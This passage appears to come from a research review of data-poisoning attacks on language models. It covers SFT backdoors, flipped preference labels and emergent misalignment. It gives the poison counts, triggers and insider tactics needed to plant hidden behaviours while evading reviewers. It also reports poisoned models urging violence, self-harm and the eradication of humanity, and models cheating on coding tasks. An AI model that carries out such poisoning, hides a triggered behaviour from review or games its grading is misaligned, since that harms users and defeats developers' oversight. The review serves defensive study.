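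For each model, the team tried 16 versions of the attack. In the version that worked best, 11 of the 12 models had success rates above 70%, and the highest was 91.5%. The average over all versions and models was 38.8%. On unrelated tasks, the chosen content appeared less than 0.5% of the time on average. Model size made no consistent difference.

Two features of the design helped the attacker. None of the clean examples came from the poem task, so no clean poems counteracted the backdoor. A few hundred ordinary poems in the dataset would probably weaken it. Training also went through the data six times, so the models processed poisoned examples 60 times in all. Repeated examples are not equivalent to distinct ones, but 60 is within the range that GPT-3.5 needed for the German backdoor in a single pass.

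The method of fine-tuning mattered even more. Most runs used LoRA, which needs less computation because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In a comparison of methods, the attack's average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with training all the weights. Sun and colleagues think that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in fewer weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which is about the usual difference between the two methods. That could account for part of the gap, since the learning rate had a large effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

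Sun and colleagues also found a possible defence. When they trained the models to predict the prompts as well as the answers, the average attack success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%.

PoisonForge can't show whether the count or the fraction of poisoned examples matters more, because both were the same in nearly all its datasets. It does show that some poisoned examples work better than others. Answers that mentioned one fixed item five times gave an average success rate of 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for a single mention.

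### Why a loyalty takes more

Lamerton and Roger give the clearest comparison of a simple backdoor with a complicated one. In addition to the secret loyalty, they gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a backdoor in which one fixed sentence triggered one fixed statement about the same politician. The model learned this backdoor abruptly between 640 and 832 training samples, and its success rate reached 100% by 896. The loyalty succeeded only about 70% of the time, even with the full file of about 60,000 conversations.

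Even the fixed backdoor was imprecise at first. With around 1,024 samples, the model gave the planted statement in reply to 21% of inputs without the trigger, which users would soon have noticed. That share didn't fall to 1% until 16,000 samples. So in this setup, a few hundred samples were enough to make the backdoor work but not to keep it hidden.

It is unclear why this backdoor needed hundreds of samples when others needed tens. One possible reason is that Lamerton and Roger penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on ordinary chats. They also counted all the samples the model had seen, which may include clean ones.

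When the trigger and the response are both fixed, every poisoned example strengthens the same link between them. Once the link is strong enough, further examples add little, so a few hundred examples, and often a few dozen, can be enough to teach a model a simple behaviour even in a large dataset.

The loyalty had a more complicated condition, which depended on the user's views and intentions and on which politician would benefit. Many of the training conversations therefore taught the model when to refuse. Lamerton and Roger trained another copy of the model without these counterexamples, and its success rate was slightly higher, at 77%. But it also misbehaved in 22% of conversations where the user's views did not meet the condition, and in 19% of those about a different politician, mostly ones who resembled the intended one. It even misbehaved in 39% of conversations where the user held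 extreme views *against* the politician, so what it had learned was closer to responding to extreme talk about the politician than to loyalty.

How far a model generalises from a few examples also depends on the categories it already has. In PoisonForge, one set of 10 poisoned examples contained seven different years from a certain range. After training, models used an average of 39 different years from that range, and 82% of the years they wrote had never appeared in the poisoned examples. The same approach mostly failed with people's names, because the models repeated two or three names from the training data. Whether an insider could plant a broad behaviour with only a few examples might depend on whether the model already has a clear concept for it from pretraining, which it does not for loyalty to one politician under three conditions at once.

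Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap between their two backdoors to the complexity of the behaviour. That seems likely to be a large part of it, but the loyalty backdoor also involved long conversations and encouraged violence, which the model's earlier safety training discouraged, whereas the fixed statement was harmless. They also report no results for smaller loyalty datasets, so the minimum could be far below the 60,000 examples they used.

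### The counts side by side

The Llama count in the first row comes from Souly and colleagues' fitted curve. The other figures are measured results.

| Source | Model | Behaviour | Poison count | Dataset size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complies with harmful requests | About 30 to 34 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 80% success |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 80% success |
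| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1B and 8B | Gives a fixed reply, often followed by harmful content | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Reply nearly always; harmful content 60% to 80% |
| Bowers and colleagues | Qwen3 8B classifier | Passes harmful requests | 32 | About 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 | Nearly 100% success |
| Bowers and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier | Passes harmful requests | 32 or 128 | Not published | 67 or 100 of 100 |
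| Sun and colleagues | 12 open models, 2B to 32B | Adds chosen content to one type of task | 10, seen six times each | About 1,000 | Above 70% in the best version for 11 models; 38.8% on average |
| Lamerton and Roger | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Gives a fixed statement | 640 to 832 samples seen | Not stated separately | Sharp rise, then 100% by 896 |
| Lamerton and Roger | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Shows a flexible loyalty | Not varied | 60,237 conversations, including counterexamples | 69.5% success |

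The rows are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different learning rates, numbers of passes and definitions of success. Souly and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Bowers and colleagues varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, but they tested only simple behaviours with fixed triggers. Lamerton and Roger also mixed ordinary chat into the data that trained a loyalty into their models, and the loyalty's success rate stayed between 55.5% and 64.5% as the poisoned share fell from 12.5% to 3.125%. But each run trained the model on poisoned samples about 48,000 times. None of these teams tested a broad loyalty with a small number of poisoned examples.

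The datasets were also small by developers' standards. OLMo 2's SFT dataset has more than nine times as many prompts as the largest one here. Extending Souly and colleagues' curve to 10 million examples would add only about two to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate, but nobody has run that experiment. The clean data was also cruder than a developer would use. When the team fine-tuned Llama on it without any poison, the model's score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering in the multiple-choice format.

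Most of these tests measured the backdoor right after fine-tuning, before any later training could remove it. The experimenters could also see their results and try other numbers of poisoned examples, while an insider might get only one attempt and might not know the learning rate in advance. A cautious insider would therefore probably plant more than the minimum, perhaps 100 or 200 examples when 50 might be enough, which would give a reviewer more chances to find one.

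## Experiments on poisoned preference data

The experiments described so far poisoned example answers. In preference data, an insider can instead falsify the label that records which answer is better. The effect depends on whether the developer uses the data to train a reward model or to train the assistant directly.

### What one flipped label does

The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores, $\Delta = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$, into a probability of preference, $P = \sigma(\Delta)$. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons.

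Training a reward model lowers the sum of $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ over the preference pairs, where $\Delta$ is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Each pair pushes its own $\Delta$ upwards with a strength of $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, which is close to 1 when the model scores the rejected response far higher and close to 0 when it scores the chosen response far higher.

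Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and a partly trained reward model scores a refusal at 2 and a compliant answer at 0. These scores imply an 88% chance that the refusal is the preferred answer. If the label correctly prefers the refusal, the loss is 0.13 and training widens the gap between the scores, with a gradient of magnitude 0.12. If an insider has flipped the label, the loss is 2.13 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about seven times as large, at 0.88.

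Even so, a few flips scattered at random won't reverse the scores. If 5% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, training settles at a score gap of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9, still strongly in favour of the refusal. To plant a backdoor, the insider also puts the trigger in the prompt of every flipped pair. If no clean pair contains the trigger, all the labels on triggered prompts are wrong, and the gap on those prompts can fall below zero.

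### A reward model that fails on cue

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 pairs, in which people had picked the more harmless of two replies. They added a trigger to randomly chosen prompts, flipped the labels for those prompts, and trained reward models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the reply that people had originally preferred.

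| Flipped pairs | Share of dataset | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 212 | 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| About 1,280 | 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| About 2,130 | 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 4,253 | 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

If the trigger reversed all the judgements of a model that agrees with people on 73% of pairs, agreement would drop to 27%. Poisoning 5% of the data produced nearly all of that drop, and poisoning 212 pairs produced about two-thirds of it. Accuracy without the trigger never fell, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the poisoning.

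Rando and Tramèr then used the reward models to train assistants with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. In the main experiment, the backdoor appeared in the finished assistant only when they had flipped at least 5% of the pairs. But at 3%, a weaker backdoor appeared when they ran PPO over the prompts twice, and a backdoor limited to one harmful topic also worked, though it carried over poorly to other topics.

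They infer that the fraction of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training, because two passes at 3% worked less well than one pass at 5%. But the model may learn less from repeated prompts than from new ones, and they never varied the size of the dataset, so the experiment can't show whether poisoning the assistant required 5% of the pairs or about 2,000 of them.

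### Why the assistant can escape

PPO trains the assistant, $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the assistant's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rando and Tramèr point out that a poisoner can choose the prompts for this stage but not the answers. A corrupted reward model may give harmful answers high scores, but this has no effect if the assistant never writes one.

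Suppose the starting model complies with one triggered request in 1,000 and answers each prompt once. With 212 triggered prompts, it will probably write no harmful answers, so there will be nothing to reward. With 2,130, it will write about two. Adding poisoned pairs therefore helps the insider in two ways: it makes the reward model more confident, and it gives the assistant more chances to produce a harmful answer that is then rewarded. The second benefit requires the developer to reuse prompts in both stages, as Rando and Tramèr assumed. If the developer uses separate prompts for reinforcement learning, the trigger may never appear in that stage.

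In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) give evidence for this explanation. They tried to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as a soft drink or refugees, in a positive or negative light. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs (4.6%) to a dataset of 44,000 pairs, and 3,500 (1%) to another of 349,000. They also put 1,000 and 2,000 of the planted answers into the SFT data, so the experiments don't measure the effect of preference poisoning alone.

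The model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model chose the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. An attack counted as successful if at least 10% of the top-ranked answers contained the mention the attacker wanted and the share was rising. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve positive cases, the mention appeared in at least 95% of test answers, even when it was irrelevant. Because the mentions appeared without a trigger, a developer would almost certainly have noticed them.

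Every attack succeeded if the model already included the attacker's desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers after SFT. If such mentions are spread evenly over prompts, a rate of 5.3% gives an 82% chance that at least one of 32 answers contains one, compared with 3% at a rate of 0.1%. Baumgärtner and colleagues also ranked the poisoned model's answers with a clean reward model, which rarely chose answers containing the mention until they were in the majority. They recommend taking SFT data and reward-model data from different sources. That would help against someone who can poison only one public dataset, but not against an insider who can edit both.

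In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the SFT data and the reward-model data separately and together. Poisoning 5% of the reward-model data after a clean SFT stage produced no meaningful backdoor in Qwen3 1.7B. Poisoning the SFT data and then running clean PPO also failed. The backdoor worked when they poisoned 90 SFT examples as well as the reward-model data, presumably because the model now sometimes complied when the trigger appeared, and PPO could reward that compliance.

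This conflicts with a footnote in which Rando and Tramèr say that their attack works even when the SFT data is clean. The difference may come from the starting models. Sanderson and colleagues included 4,500 refusal examples in SFT, while Rando and Tramèr used only the preferred replies from the Anthropic data. Rando and Tramèr's model was therefore probably more likely to write something harmful by chance.

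### Training on the pairs directly

DPO needs no separate reward model because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the assistant's own probabilities (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, 2026). The harmful answer is already in the dataset row, so the assistant does not have to come up with it. This should make DPO easier to poison, and papers often cite a very low poisoning rate as evidence. *SAFER* (2025), for example, reports that 0.5% poisoned data was enough.

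That figure comes from *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), and it depends on which pairs the attacker flips. The researchers first trained a model on the clean dataset, then flipped the pairs on which it most strongly favoured the correct answer. After five passes over the data with 0.5% of pairs flipped (about 212), GPT-4 rated a Llama 2 model's triggered answers 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness on average. When the pairs were chosen at random, flipping 0.5% had almost no effect, and it took 4% to reach the same level of harmfulness. With random flips, DPO therefore needed about as much poisoned data as PPO did in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

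An outside annotator usually can't train a model on the developer's full dataset to find the best pairs to poison, but an insider might be able to. The best pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, so an attacker who selected pairs using the wrong model might lose most of the advantage. *SAFER* cites an even lower figure of 0.3%, but that attack also used selected pairs, and it targeted reward models.

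Random flips worked at a lower fraction in a later experiment. Sanderson and colleagues got 100% success on Qwen3 1.7B by flipping a random 2% of the pairs, or about 850 pairs if they used the whole Anthropic subset.

Training a model with DPO on a poisoned preference pair doesn't always make it write the planted answer, because DPO rewards raising that answer's probability relative to the correct answer's. Suppose the planted answer's probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, while the correct answer's falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100. The loss goes down because the correct answer's probability fell by a much larger factor. But the model now writes the planted answer half as often as before, and mostly writes something other than these two answers.

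### Twenty-two models and one poison rate

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the effect of poisoning depends on the model. The experiments used DPO on 22 models after a clean SFT stage, with 3% of the preference pairs poisoned so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen company, politician or political topic. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 percentage points in another. Larger models were safer in some families and more vulnerable in others.

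The choice of trigger mattered just as much. In Llama-3-8B, an ordinary question at the end of the prompt raised mentions of one company by only 6 points, while three words or phrases that did not fit the conversation raised them by 85 to 97 points. An ordinary question may also occur in clean prompts, which would weaken the backdoor under the two-number model. The more effective triggers would also look stranger to a reviewer.

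Fu and colleagues found a roughly log-linear relation between the poison fraction and the rate of mentions. For the same company and model, their fitted line gives a mention rate of 0.06% with no poison, 0.3% at a poison fraction of 1%, 4% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The rate barely changes at small fractions and then rises steeply, which seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The fitted lines are only rough guides, since the one for a politician in the same model goes above 100% at a poison fraction of 3%.

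### Triggers that cover a whole category

Some of these backdoors responded to inputs not in the training data. In one test, Fu and colleagues added a year to every prompt and poisoned only those dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was 63 for earlier years and 27 for the poisoned years. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which never appeared in training. The model had apparently learned a trigger closer to "2024 or later" than to the two specific years.

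In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) aimed for a broader trigger, an angry user asking for help with violence. They generated thousands of angry remarks, chose a representative set, and attached them to violent requests in the same Anthropic dataset. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests with angry remarks that were not in its training data. With 10% poisoned, the rate was 85.6%.

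The angry examples caused only part of this effect. A model poisoned with a fixed, meaningless trigger instead still gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the angry requests at the lower poison rate, so the angry examples added about 24 percentage points. The models trained on angry examples also gave harmful answers to 24% to 28% of normal inputs, so they were unsafe even when the backdoor was not triggered.

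The results for PPO were only slightly weaker. With 1% of the data poisoned, Gemma-2B's attack success rate on unseen angry remarks was 57.3% with PPO and 61.7% with DPO. But Dutta and colleagues also poisoned the SFT data, which seemed to make PPO vulnerable in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

### When a model or a program does the grading

Developers increasingly use language models to compare answers, but this does not protect the labels from someone who can edit them afterwards. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues swapped the labels on 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12 points.

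An insider might instead alter the written rubric that the grading model follows. None of the experiments described here tested this. The number of poisoned examples would be a poor measure of such an attack, since one changed sentence in the rubric could affect thousands of labels. A reviewer would also have much less to check, because a rubric might be only a page or two, and any change would be easy to see if the developer keeps old versions.

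Some tasks need no preference labels, because a program can check the answer. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers often use with such checks, out of their experiments because they consider it robust to preference poisoning. An insider would have to tamper with the checking program or its answer key instead.

### Easier or harder targets than SFT data

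Poisoning preference data seems to take more examples than poisoning SFT data. The cleanest comparison comes from Sanderson and colleagues, where 90 poisoned SFT examples gave over 90% success before any preference training, and DPO alone took roughly 850 flipped pairs to reach 100%. The SFT experiments in the previous section mostly needed 10 to 100 examples for a simple behaviour. For preference data, the smallest set that produced a clearly harmful assistant had about 212 carefully chosen pairs, and random flips usually took several hundred to about 2,000.

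It is less clear that an attacker must poison a larger *fraction* of preference data. Most of these studies used the same Anthropic data, and none held the number of poisoned pairs fixed while adding clean ones. An attack that seems to need 2% of the pairs might really need 850 pairs, which would be a smaller fraction of a larger dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their second dataset was eight times larger than their first, and they succeeded on most targets in both, though they used less than twice as many poisoned pairs in the second. But they had also poisoned the SFT data, which may explain much of their success.

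On the other hand, a single wrong label is harder to notice than a bad SFT answer. A harmful answer in an SFT dataset is suspicious, but preference data about safety is full of harmful answers because the model is supposed to learn to avoid them, so a reviewer can spot a flipped pair only by checking its label. Honest annotators also disagree about labels. Suppose a reviewer uses a clean reward model that agrees with people 73% of the time, like Rando and Tramèr's, and inspects every pair where the model's ranking differs from the label. If 212 of 42,500 pairs were flipped, the reviewer would have to read about 11,600 pairs and would find about 155 flips, or one in every 75 pairs read. A better grader would shorten the list, but it would still include many pairs on which people disagree.

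Flipped labels would be even harder to spot when they concern taste, because a label that favours the longer of two acceptable answers looks like an ordinary opinion. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, which made a model write unusually long answers when a trigger appeared.

The most efficient flips should be easier to catch because they reverse the pairs with the most obvious correct answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss in a poisoned model, which caught about 60% of these flips but missed most of the randomly chosen ones. A phrase that recurs in hundreds of prompts is also easier to find by counting than one that occurs in 50.

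The available attacks also depend on the insider's job. An employee who can edit whole rows can add a trigger to the prompts, but a contractor who only ranks answers can't. The contractor could flip labels without a trigger, but this is much less efficient. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the dataset, even when they chose the best pairs. To use a trigger, the contractor would have to pick a topic or name that already occurs in the prompts.

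SFT data looks like the better target for an insider who can edit only one dataset and wants to change as few rows as possible, unless later training removes the backdoor. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training reduced the success of an SFT backdoor to near zero. An insider with access to both datasets can avoid this by poisoning both. With DPO on the smallest model, about 22 poisoned SFT examples and 425 flipped pairs gave nearly 100% success, and the model learned the backdoor faster than it did from about 640 flipped pairs alone. A developer who tested each dataset separately for poison could underestimate the danger of using them together.

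## Emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning data

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general, and its worst outputs may resemble nothing in the dataset. In most of the experiments described so far, by contrast, the poisoned rows showed the behaviour they taught, so a reviewer who opened the right row would have found a harmful answer, an answer in German or a reversed label.

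### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security vulnerability the user had not asked for. Drake and Eberstadt, who reused the data in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), point out that the answers never acknowledged the flaw or stated a harmful intent.

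The main test was eight open-ended questions, none about code, such as what the model would wish for and how to make money quickly. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave essentially none. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash and argued for eradicating humanity. The rate varied a lot between models. Drake and Eberstadt give about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

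These rates depend on a judge, usually GPT-4o, which scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) sets out the original rules. The judge's refusals and code labels remove some answers, as does a coherence score below 50, and the rate is then

$$\text{misalignment rate} = \frac{\text{remaining answers with alignment below 30}}{\text{all remaining answers}}$$

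When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on the Qwen coding model, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.8% of all answers. With 400 answers, the true rate among coherent ones could plausibly be from 4.3% to 10.1%, a range that includes the original result.

### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same requests with secure code as the answers. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on Python is not enough to cause the effect.

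A second control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. The model again behaved well on the eight questions, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model's behavior depends on what the answers imply about the assistant. Giving vulnerable code to a teacher who wants it is helpful, but slipping it to someone who doesn't is malicious or at least negligent.

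The third control was a jailbroken model, which had learned to comply with harmful requests. It gave fewer harmful answers to harmless questions than the insecure-code model did, which suggests that emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusals like the one Qi and colleagues caused with ten examples. Conversely, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong sign of misalignment on a standard jailbreaking benchmark.

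### How much bad data it takes

The effect does not need all 6,000 examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that the original experiments detected misalignment with about the same amount of insecure code as their own 10% insecure mixture contained. That would be roughly 600 examples if the mixture was the size of the original dataset.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000 rows. With subtly wrong health advice, GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the answers (1,500 rows) were bad. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500 rows), and the misalignment was mild. The researchers warn that these are not minimums, since other poisoning attacks have worked with much smaller fractions.

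Emergent misalignment on ordinary questions seems to need far more bad rows than the simple SFT backdoors did, and clean data weakens it. The two-number model would predict this for a behaviour without a trigger, because every good row reduces the general tendency that the bad rows increase.

### The triggered version

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. With the trigger, it gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions more often than the ordinary insecure-code model did. Without the trigger, about 99.9% of its answers were aligned, so a developer who asked each of the eight questions 100 times would on average see fewer than one misaligned answer. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers points out that much of such a dataset could consist of good examples.

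A model fine-tuned to write vulnerable code when a cue is present also gives dangerous advice and endorses extreme views under the same cue. The Michael trigger, by contrast, produces only the response in its training rows.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether misalignment stays confined to prompts with a trigger when the fine-tuning data contains no harmless examples. Saxena fine-tuned three open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on 1,247 examples, all of harmful medical advice. Every training prompt included the same formatting instruction, which served as the trigger. The models still showed most of their misalignment on prompts with the trigger.

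| Model | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Adding the dataset's 423 good medical examples barely changed these rates. Rewording the trigger roughly halved the Qwen model's rate, to between 10% and 11%, so a tester who used a similar instruction would still have seen the problem. Misalignment was less confined to prompts with the trigger when the training data was financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even without it. Saxena thinks this is because ideas such as risk and return appear in so much general knowledge. The preprint has a single author and covers only LoRA, which was also the easier method to poison in PoisonForge.

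### Smaller models and worse advice

Other researchers soon found cleaner examples than insecure code. Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest models that would show the effect, which they called model organisms. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and even when training changed a single weight matrix in the simplest possible way. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent.

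Wang and colleagues generated wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on the wrong answers from any one field, but not after training on correct answers to the same questions. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests was about as susceptible, so the effect can't depend on undoing that training. Reinforcement learning also made a reasoning model misaligned when the grader rewarded bad answers, even though the model received only a score and no bad text to imitate.

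### A persona from pretraining

To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 features out of 2.1 million whose activity had risen most, and artificially strengthened each one to see its effect. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in web text. Several others responded to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice.

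Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because this makes thousands of those answers more probable at once, which lowers the loss. The model also takes on the character's other habits. In terms of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the bad rows select a character the model had already learned.

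Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The persona is probably only part of the cause. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona's direction from a misaligned Qwen model's activations, its misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%. When they pushed a model away from that direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%.

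The fine-tuning method also affects misalignment. A FAR.AI article, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposes that constrained methods, which can change a model in only a few ways, push it towards amplifying a persona instead of learning the narrow task. Drake and Eberstadt's results on insecure code fit this explanation. In Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA, a constrained method, gave a misalignment rate of 3.4%, and training all the weights gave 0.3%. But the explanation can't be general, because training all the weights on bad medical advice gave a rate of about 22%.

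### How easily good data reverses it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, about 140 examples in total, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned after the same number of updates. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the general misbehaviour without fully undoing the training that caused it.

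Rao and colleagues also saw a rapid recovery at first, after about 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared. They worked with one Qwen model, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it is a reason not to rely on 140 good rows as a general remedy.

The recovery also looks less complete when the test questions resemble the bad data. Before any repair, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the eight questions rose from 20% to 65% when Betley and colleagues worded the prompts to suggest a coding task. Dubiński and colleagues studied what happens to this stronger effect after the usual remedies.

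### Conditional misalignment

Researchers tested three remedies: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. An inoculation prompt is an instruction added to the bad examples during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested or acceptable. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to the instruction and drop it when the instruction is absent. The teaching control works in a similar way.

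All three remedies greatly reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts. Dubiński and colleagues then changed the prompts to resemble the training data, for example by asking for each answer inside a code template.

| Training | Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat data | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat data | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
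| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| False trivia answers with an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 21.6% |

The most worrying results come from mixing insecure code with other fine-tuning data. GPT-4o looked well behaved on ordinary prompts even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Under the code template, the rate of misaligned answers was almost as high with 20% insecure code as with 90%, and some conditional misalignment remained at 5%.

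Mixing also hid the problem when the good and bad rows looked alike. In one recipe dataset, the fish recipes included a poisonous ingredient and the others were safe. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a version with 20% fish recipes, it gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and its score on a truthfulness test didn't fall. When Dubiński and colleagues gave three of the questions a seaside theme, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

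Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. Only 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about 10 out of 2,400, which is too few to say much about, although the original GPT-4o gave none. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that more misalignment remained in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that later safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

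Dubiński and colleagues divide the effect of bad data into a general tendency ($a$ in the two-number model) and a tendency tied to context ($b$). Chat examples contain no code, so they lower $a$ and leave $b$ mostly unchanged. If this is right, a developer who wants to dilute insecure code should add secure code as well as polite conversation, because only the secure code has the relevant cue.

### Inoculation prompts as triggers

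An inoculation prompt makes the behavior learned from the bad rows depend on an instruction, so the prompt can itself become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under an instruction that described the assistant as malicious. The model then behaved well with no instruction, but it gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions, such as one asking it to be direct and honest. Those instructions did not produce misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

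A second experiment used a small set of answers that had led GPT-4.1 to identify as Adolf Hitler in 31% of replies when a formatting cue was present. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the rate was close to 100%. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, though the rates varied widely between runs.

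Clarke and colleagues got a similar result from milder data, in which the assistant exploits the stated grading criteria on low-stakes tasks. Under the inoculation prompt, the model's misalignment rate was 6.7% after training on these examples alone, and 15.7% when they made up a fifth of an otherwise clean dataset.

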